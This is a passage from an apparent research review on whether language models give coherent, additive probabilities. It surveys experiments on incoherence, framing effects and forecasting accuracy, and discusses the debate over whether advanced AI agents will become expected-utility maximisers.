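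All seven models were nearly coherent on the simple items when the records gave every number. Haiku's average gap was only 0.11 when a fault-finding log used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, but it rose to 0.80 on items that combined verbal evidence with a claim made of several linked parts. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap on those items was 0.16.

The persistent gaps are hard to explain with a single additive probability and a uniform pull towards one half. In the textile example, a noise rate of 0.1 raises the direct answer to 0.346 and the implied total to 0.335, a gap of only 0.04 in log-odds. The pull affects both sides of the comparison, so most of it cancels. A credal set does not obviously explain the gaps better. A model that always reported the lower probability would give direct answers at or above the implied total on every item, and one that always reported the upper probability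 would give answers at or below it. But Potash found that the gaps varied mainly from item to item and leaned little in either direction.

### GPT-5 and 553 people

Imannezhad and colleagues make the most direct comparison with people. They ran GPT-5 in 553 sessions, giving it the age, gender, education and home state of one human participant in each, and asked it the same 78 questions about the 2020 American election.

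| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss when adding Trump's and Biden's chances in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Answers for "A and B" above the answer for A or for B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those above both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Answers for "A or B" below the answer for A or for B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked GPT-4o for the probabilities of 100 uncertain claims and their negations. In 59 per cent of cases, the two probabilities added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1. GPT-5's near-perfect totals seem to be a large improvement, although its task was easier because it could see its recent answers.

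Sessions in which GPT-5 made more of its remaining errors about "and" also had more errors about "or", with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. A single mistake could cause both errors. Suppose GPT-5 gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.4, but gives "A and B" 0.45, which is too high. If it then calculates "A or B" by the correct rule, it gets 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 0.65, which is too low by the same amount. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 resembles an early quantum model of judgment, but acknowledge that the correlation may be a by-product of how rare its errors were.

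Because GPT-5 may also have known who won in 2020, the researchers repeated the test with 100 of the personas and unnamed candidates in 2028. The error rate fell further, to 12.9 per cent for "and" and 14.7 per cent for "or", so knowledge of the result does not explain the good performance.

### Links, remarks and framing

Incoherence grows when questions have more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar showed this with GPT-OSS-120B by comparing sets of eight questions about two stocks. Four questions asked about the four ranges for stock A, and the other four each paired a range for A with a range for B. In the linked sets, the four pairs all used the same range for A, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the other sets, each pair used a different range for A, so no such equation applied. The linked sets allowed an extra profit of 0.00097. A similar test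 with two days instead of two stocks gave an extra 0.0021, which is as large as the whole profit in the basic test.

Irrelevant remarks reduced coherence more. The researchers tested seven short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of them made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and some raised the profit about tenfold. The most harmful were an expression of optimism and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent.

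A small pull towards 70 per cent would be enough to do this. If every answer moved 5 per cent of the way towards 0.7, the probabilities of the four ranges would sum to 1.09, and a bettor could make about 0.02 per unit staked by selling the model a ticket on each range. Treating the user's optimism as evidence about the stock would not justify this total, because evidence should raise some probabilities and lower others, leaving the sum at 1.

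Useful information had mixed effects. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when the prompt included the number of the 60 past returns that fell in each range. It became much less coherent when instructed to count the returns in each range itself and then apply its judgment. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it more. These tests used only this model, so other models may react differently.

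Framing can change probabilities even when it hardly changes decisions. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, described either as gains or as losses. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 responses to an edited version of the problem, but describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by an average of 10.7 percentage points. In the original version, the loss description raised that probability, so the effect is not a fixed, human-like taste for risk when facing losses. These probabilities measure Jev's support for an option rather than its credence in an event, so they provide only limited evidence about additivity.

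Some effects of wording are reasonable. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a new piece of information after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 configurations, the "learned" wording moved probabilities further in the expected direction, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. A coherent reasoner should also give less weight to an anonymous report. It seems less reasonable that, in several configurations, the anonymous wording made the model more likely to move the wrong way, so that information supporting a conclusion lowered its probability.

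### Asking everything at once

Andrews and Sarkar nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by putting all 14 questions in one prompt. The remaining profit from betting against its answers was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but grouping events with weaker logical links made the answers less coherent than asking about each event separately.

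A smaller effect appears in newer models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used short character sketches, including one of a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz. The models judged how likely it was that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck, and how likely it was that he both drives one and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the combined statement 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher, relative to the single statement, when the two were judged in separate calls than when they were judged in the same call. Even in separate calls, Sonnet, and Gemini at its higher reasoning setting, rated the combined statement as less probable than the single one on average.

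A model's answers can add up within one prompt without reflecting any knowledge of the parts. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked models for the populations of American census tracts and of the smaller block groups inside them. Populations must add up just as probabilities do. When a model gave all the figures together, they did add up, because it chose a total for the tract and then divided it, often in proportion to land area. Its block-group figures were never more accurate than those from an equal split of its own total. For GPT-5.4 they were clearly worse, with an error of 38.2 per cent against 30.8 per cent for the equal split.

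When asked about each block group separately and given the tract's total, GPT-5.4 divided the total by about three, regardless of the number of block groups. Its estimates therefore summed to about a third less than the total for tracts with two block groups, and to more than the total for tracts with five. Grok 4.7 estimated tract populations to within 4 per cent, but its separate estimates for the block groups summed to 24 per cent less than its own estimate for the tract. These models seem to have more information about tracts than about the block groups within them.

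### Repetition and longer reasoning

Averaging the answers to a repeated question helps only if they vary. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same in all five attempts, so averaging made little difference. Potash's results suggest that rewording the question would remove more of the error, especially for GLM.

Longer reasoning did not clearly improve coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent of Potash's seven models and used the fewest reasoning tokens, while Grok used about 18 times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol and had a larger gap. Different companies trained these models in different ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Comparing one model's answers to the three wordings of a question is fairer, because the model and the difficulty stay the same. Answers were neither more nor less coherent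 on the wordings where a model reasoned longer, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.13, none distinguishable from zero. Those differences in length arose by chance, however, and Potash did not test giving one model a much larger reasoning budget.

### Inconsistency and error

More coherent models also tend to forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Ranking the 15 models by arbitrage profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, arbitrage profits differed by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would improve their scores.

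Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found a similar link in older models, using ten checks on forecasts of real events. One check was that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of "P and Q". Failures of this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Failures to make an event and its negation sum to 1 were less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively.

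General ability explains part of the link, since better models are both more consistent and more accurate. As a comparison, Paleka and colleagues measured how well a general knowledge test predicted the Brier score. Its correlations were 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, only slightly below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten consistency checks combined. (A second measure of inconsistency did better, with 0.85 and 0.66.)

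Potash avoids this problem by comparing questions within each model. In all seven models, questions with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on questions with a gap above 0.5 as on questions with a gap of at most 0.1.

Some of this follows from arithmetic. If the direct answer and the implied total differ by 0.5, their errors must add up to at least 0.5, but this doesn't show which is wrong. On Haiku's most inconsistent questions, the implied total had an average error of 1.41, against 0.89 for the direct answer. The direct answer was still 2.6 times as far off as on Haiku's consistent questions. A large gap therefore also seems to indicate that a question is hard for the model, which would be useful to someone who doesn't know the right answer. A small gap is weaker evidence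 of accuracy, because both answers can be wrong in the same way.

It is also unclear which answer to trust. Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, repeatedly split a population into two subgroups, asked models about each subgroup, and combined the answers, weighted by subgroup size. The result often matched human data better than the model's direct answer about the whole population. They call this the "macro fallacy" and suggest that models have information about subgroups that they don't use when asked about everyone.

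Potash found no such general advantage. The total built from the parts was closer to the truth on only 39 to 49 per cent of questions, depending on the model. On the questions where each model was most inconsistent, that total was the better answer 64 per cent of the time for Gemini but only 28 per cent for Haiku. The census results also favour the whole over the parts. The tasks differ in what a model is likely to know already. It has probably read a lot about people of a given age or region, but it has to work out a source's reliability from a few records, and it may know almost nothing about a particular block group.

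Making answers more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and then adjusted its forecasts to remove the profit a bettor could make from their inconsistency. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. This is compatible with the theorem that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival with a lower total penalty, because the theorem concerns the total over all the related questions, while the system kept only the adjusted answer to the original one.

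### What a mismatch between sessions means

The separate-session tests combine answers that the model never gave together. Andrews and Sarkar stress that their measure applies to a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs. GPT-OSS-120B could respect the relationships between all 14 events when it saw them at once, so at least some of its incoherence came from working out each answer in isolation. It may have no stored credence in an event before someone asks about it. If so, a sum above or below 1 reflects how the model produces answers, and it would be a mistake to read it as a settled non-additive belief, such as a lower or upper probability.

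Whatever its cause, the mismatch matters to users because two people who ask related questions in separate sessions can receive conflicting advice. A bettor could also exploit the difference.

Passing a check can be equally misleading. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used, including the ones for negation and paraphrase. It fails the three that require multiplying probabilities or adding the probabilities of exclusive events. On the news questions, failures of those three checks, when measured by the bettor's profit, correlated most strongly with forecasting error.

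The models Potash tested also passed the simple checks. Haiku's probabilities for the states of a hidden fact typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, even though it had the largest gaps when it had to combine them. DeepSeek and GLM each made a mistake on a question about batteries. Both gave the right probability for every part, but when asked what would happen if someone imposed a particular charging method, they reported how often batteries charged that way had kept their capacity. That frequency didn't answer the question, because technicians had not chosen the method at random. DeepSeek gave 0.67, while its correct answers to the parts implied 0.605.

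## Will advanced agents become coherent?

Some strong language models already give nearly coherent probabilities. A long-standing prediction in AI safety is that sufficiently advanced agents will act as if they maximise expected utility. An expected utility maximiser has one additive probability and one utility function (a number for how much it wants each outcome), and it picks the action with the highest average utility.

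In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will converge on the rational agent described in John von Neumann's work on economics. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the prediction in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), using the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. Such a series of trades is called a money pump.

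The person's strategy is dominated, which means that another available strategy is better in some way they care about and worse in none. The argument for the prediction runs as follows:

1. If an agent does not act as an expected-utility maximiser, someone can lead it into dominated choices.
2. Advanced agents will avoid dominated choices.
3. Advanced agents will therefore look like expected-utility maximisers.

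Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He adds that a powerful machine may still look coherent to people who cannot spot its mistakes. Another machine might spot them, though.

### Beliefs, preferences and behaviour

The Dutch-book theorem applies only to beliefs. Someone with perfectly additive credences can still prefer pizzas in a circle.

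The standard result for preferences, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, states that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that a preference between two options survive when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs everything else. The theorem is not about losses, so it cannot show that an agent that breaks an axiom will suffer one.

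Behaviour over time is harder to test, because any sequence of actions maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) discusses this point, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah had argued earlier. For example, a creature twitching on the ground maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Similarly, a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been money-pumped if they wanted the trip. The prediction that advanced agents will become coherent therefore has content only if we assume something about what the agent wants, such as more money rather than less.

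### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first premise. He argues that no theorem shows that agents with incomplete preferences must choose dominated options. The theorems people cite either assume completeness or constrain only credences.

An agent's preferences are incomplete if it has a gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar.

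Imprecise credences can produce such gaps. Suppose the technician's credal set puts the probability of cause A between 0.4 and 0.7, and the technician prefers one option to another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. A bet that pays 100 if the cause is A is then worth between 40 and 70. The technician has no preference between this bet and any certain amount strictly between 40 and 70, so raising a certain 45 to 46 does not create one. With an exact credence of 0.5, the technician would be indifferent at 50 and have a definite preference at every other amount.

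The gap depends on the decision rule as well as the credal set. A technician who follows the worst-case rule values the bet at exactly 40 and has complete preferences, but violates independence, as people do when they make the common choices in Ellsberg's urn problem.

### Two swaps

Suppose the technician has a guaranteed 46 and can swap it for the bet, then swap the bet for a guaranteed 45.

| Plan | Final holding | Value if A is at 0.4 | Value if A is at 0.7 |
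|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 46 | Certain 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Swap once | The bet | 40 | 70 |
| Swap twice | Certain 45 | 45 | 45 |

The technician's preferences permit each swap, but making both leaves the technician with 45 instead of 46. Thornley answers that the preferences do not require either swap, so the agent can follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one it has turned down. Under this rule, a technician who has turned down the 46 must refuse the 45 and keep the bet. This violates no preference, because the technician has none between the bet and the 45.

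The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which choices are coming, can predict its own decisions and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule causes a problem only if it forbids Y for being worse than X, while the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X.

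Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms of expected utility theory, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploited, those three arguments do not apply to it either.

### Costs of the rule and reasons to fill the gaps

The rule makes choices depend on history. A technician who gave up 46 for the bet must refuse 45 for it, while a technician who received the same bet as a gift may accept. Elga's objection about Sally applies, since accepting has the same consequences for both technicians. The objection matters if the question is what rationality requires, but it doesn't prevent an engineer from building the rule into a machine.

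The rule also handles Elga's two bets if the agent counts every outcome it could have reached as turned down. An agent that refuses the first bet has turned down the certain 5 dollars that the two bets together would have brought. It must then take the second bet, because refusing would leave it with nothing.

Bounded agents will find the rule harder to follow, because they cannot foresee every choice. If someone unexpectedly withdraws the bet and offers the technician 45 or 44, the rule forbids both. Agents also need a record of what they turned down, which is a problem for an AI system that runs as many copies without shared memory. One copy could sell the bet for 45 while another buys an identical one for 65, and the owner would lose 20. A single fixed price for the bet would prevent this loss without a shared record, so the owner has a reason to fill the gap.

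Following the rule also narrows the gap in practice. If the technician turns down 46 for the bet and later turns down 60, they can no longer sell it for less than 60. To an observer, their preferences would gradually look more complete, at least for options like those they had already faced.

Grace gives a similar example of an agent that has no settled preference about whether to trade between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. She thinks the agent is more likely to settle on an exact rate, such as twelve, than to acquire a strange new goal that makes its old behaviour coherent.

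Her main argument is that coherence arguments can change how likely a behaviour is without ruling any behaviour out. She describes an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one for $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function makes this exact sequence ideal. But if the assistant actually wants better memberships and more money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

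Grace sees three ways this force toward coherence could act: agents may reform themselves, their makers may reform them, or coherent agents may outcompete the rest. She does not claim to know how strong the force is, and notes that humans still break the independence axiom after hundreds of thousands of years.

### Exploitation and self-correction

For exploitation to make an agent more coherent, someone must find an inconsistency, be able to trade on it, and gain more than the search costs. In the tests by Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B would have lost about $2 on average for every $1,000 staked. The search for such profits can be automated. Dragonevskiy trained a small network to bet against a language model, giving the network four real inconsistencies and four decoys at a time. Its only inputs were the prices and surface features of the statements, and it learned to put about 75 per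 cent of its stake on the real inconsistencies, up from about half.

An agent can also protect itself by quoting separate buying and selling prices, or by refusing to trade. Pressure from exploiters therefore favours agents that avoid sure loss, but an agent can do this with a credal set and doesn't need a single additive probability.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to correct its own incoherence. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, the likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. Detection is a serious obstacle for a bounded agent because checking a large set of credences for coherence is NP-complete, although small groups are easy to check.

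Correcting an inconsistency does not always improve the answers. Dragonevskiy moved a small model's credences to the nearest coherent values without further training. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on statements paired with their negations. It fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent on statements paired with paraphrases, because making two answers agree sometimes moved the better one towards the worse.

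### Rewards for accurate forecasts

Training is a more direct source of pressure toward coherence, but its effect depends on the reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned high rewards. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that rewarding only right answers can make confidence less reliable even as accuracy improves, because a confident mistake is penalized no more than a cautious one.

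Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used a reward that depends on confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 52,000 forecasting questions made from news articles. The model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right, and scored $1-(1-q)^2$ if it was right and $-q^2$ if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

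$$p\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2,$$

which is highest when q = p. Honest confidence is therefore the best policy.

This score alone gave the model little reason to attempt hard questions. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, and the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.11 without changing the best q. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 per cent.

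They then ran the ten consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues devised. These are some of the average violations, measured by a bettor's profit.

| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| "A and B" against A and B | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Paraphrases | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| An event and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |

The overall improvement is 15 per cent. (The paper's main text gives 44 per cent, which does not match its detailed results.) Perfectly accurate probabilities would have to be coherent, but a model that is still learning can become more accurate and less coherent on some questions. The reward never compared a question with its negation, so it did not directly discourage the worst of these results.

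### What predicting text rewards

Language models first learn by predicting text, and Dragonevskiy's two-author case shows how this can reward incoherence. Two equally prolific authors disagree about a claim, and the one who asserts it wrote 70 per cent of the formal text but only 30 per cent of the informal text. A perfect predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in formal text and 0.3 in informal text.

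More generally, suppose one author writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the other with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The best predictions are then these probabilities, and a bettor's sure profit is their difference, ρ, which is 0.4 in the example.

Training penalises the coherent alternative, which is to give the claim the same probability in both styles. The loss on each document is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the author wrote. If authors affirm the claim 70% of the time in one style and 30% in the other, predicting those rates gives an average loss of 0.611, while predicting 0.5 in both styles gives 0.693. Within each style, the credences in the claim and its negation still sum to 1. The credences conflict only between styles, and no term in the loss depends on whether they agree across styles.

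A reward for accuracy should make the two answers more similar, since the style of the question doesn't change whether the claim is true. But it can do so only for claims that someone can check. It could even reproduce the difference if formal questions in the training set were more often about true claims.

Dragonevskiy looked for such conflicts by asking small Qwen2.5 models about the same statements in Russian and English, with different answer formats. A bettor's average profit per unit staked was 0.151 against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.021 against the 3-billion model, and 0.064 against the 7-billion model. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but its median inconsistency about river lengths was 0.48 out of a possible 0.5. This fits the two-author result, though differences in how well the models handled the two languages could also have contributed.

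### Training with a penalty for incoherence

Andrews proposes adding explicit penalties to training for incoherent probabilities and for choices that no utility function could explain. He stresses that a model could avoid all these penalties and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

Dragonevskiy's training experiments illustrate the danger. He penalised the 1.5-billion-parameter model by the profit a bettor could make from its answers about negations and from differences between formats. In four runs, the median profit from negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 with ordinary training. But in half the runs, the model's credences no longer tracked which statements were true. A model can avoid the penalty by giving every statement a credence of 0.5, or by giving extreme credences that are consistent with each other regardless of the facts.

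He then added a Brier penalty (the squared error) on statements whose truth was known, and trained ten models with each method.

| | Ordinary training | Brier penalty only | Brier and incoherence penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit from two formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

With both penalties, accuracy on new facts was 84.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent after ordinary training, and eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The Brier penalty alone did not reduce disagreement between formats in this experiment, although rewarding accuracy should help in principle.

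The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, where it halved the profit from differences between formats. It was less stable on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where one of four runs collapsed. Four later runs with different settings did not collapse, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

Some models look coherent because they are almost always certain. A model that assigns a credence of 1 to a statement and 0 to its negation passes the test even if the statement is false. Dragonevskiy measured certainty on a scale where a credence of 0.5 scores 0 and a credence of 0 or 1 scores 1. On this scale, 0.95 scores about 0.71. Before his training, the 7-billion-parameter model typically scored close to 1, and at least nine in ten of its answers scored 0.70 or more. Its nearly perfect coherence within a single format is therefore weak evidence of good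 reasoning. The smallest model was much less certain, so larger models may appear more coherent partly because they are more overconfident.

Training on coherent examples is an alternative to penalties. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, worry that penalties could disrupt training and depend on unreliable measures of rationality, so they trained a forecasting model on invented shoppers who maximise utility. Its errors in predicting real people's choices fell by 17 to 31 per cent, although only 20 of the 154 people were fully consistent.

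### Do language models have coherent preferences?

The best-known evidence for the prediction comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

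These results support transitivity but are much weaker evidence for completeness. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not report a gap in their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive choices as a sign of completeness, but an agent with a gap may also choose decisively, for example by following a habit. A better test would take two options that the model chooses about equally often and add a small benefit to one. An indifferent model should then shift clearly towards the improved option, while a model with a gap should change little.

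Later studies suggest that the result depends on the model's task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), one utility ranking per topic predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices by seven models, but the paper reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

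Language models are less consistent in their numerical judgments than in their choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for judgments such as how much a person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, and the inconsistencies were large. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result does not show that their own preferences are incoherent, but it matters for any agent that shops on a user's behalf.

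A language model's choices can also fit a utility function automatically. When the model answers with one token, its probabilities always match a standard economic model of noisy choice, in which each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to read utilities directly from the model. A stronger test of coherence is whether an option keeps its utility when the list of options changes. The paper reports that a model was successfully trained to have a chosen attitude to risk, but that choices also depended on the order of the options and on which other options were present.

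### A different kind of incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, challenge the idea that more capable systems will pursue goals consistently. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance. It is a separate property from additivity, since a model could give probabilities that are additive on every attempt but differ between attempts.

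A model can have lower bias and variance than another and still score worse on error-incoherence. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, while a larger one has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.005. The larger model's error-incoherence is 33 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the small one.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety questions. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question also had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, even though accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions, but similar or higher error-incoherence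 on the hardest.

Averaging E attempts divides the variance by about E. In the example above, averaging ten attempts by the larger model would reduce its error-incoherence from 33 to about 5 per cent. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file cannot average in this way. Letting models reason more also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they tested models from 2025, and current ones handle much longer tasks. Their measure also requires a known right answer, so it cannot show whether a model consistently pursues some other goal across different tasks.

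### Which version of the prediction survives

An agent can avoid dominated choices without having both a single additive probability and complete preferences. A narrower and more plausible prediction is that an agent will stop accepting a sure loss if it can see the loss, cares about it and is able to change. The requirements for avoiding a sure loss depend on the kind of beliefs the agent has.

An agent with imprecise beliefs has to judge its bets together to avoid exploitation. Suppose an agent has a credal set for Ellsberg's urn, follows the worst-case rule, and holds one ticket on blue and one on "red or yellow". Together the tickets pay exactly 1 whichever ball is drawn. If the agent judges each ticket separately, it will pay a penny to swap blue for red and another to swap "red or yellow" for "blue or yellow". The new pair also pays exactly 1, so the agent has wasted two pennies. If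 it judges the tickets together, it will refuse to pay for the swaps. Yet it would pay for either swap if it held only the ticket being swapped, and no additive probability explains both choices. Such an agent can avoid exploitation and look like an expected-utility maximiser in each situation, but with probabilities that differ between situations.

The prediction that advanced agents will become coherent comes closest to being true if an agent's beliefs are additive with noise. Training and self-correction can then reduce the errors until reducing them further isn't worth the effort. The agent should end up nearly coherent on small groups of related questions that it often faces, and less coherent on large groups that nobody can check.

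Description-dependent credences are the most exposed to exploitation, since anyone who knows that two descriptions are equivalent can profit from the difference in credence. An advanced agent should remove the differences it recognises. It will keep some because it has not worked out that the descriptions are equivalent, as when it has not yet factored a number, and text prediction may reward it for keeping others. A more capable agent would recognise more equivalences, but no bounded agent can recognise them all.
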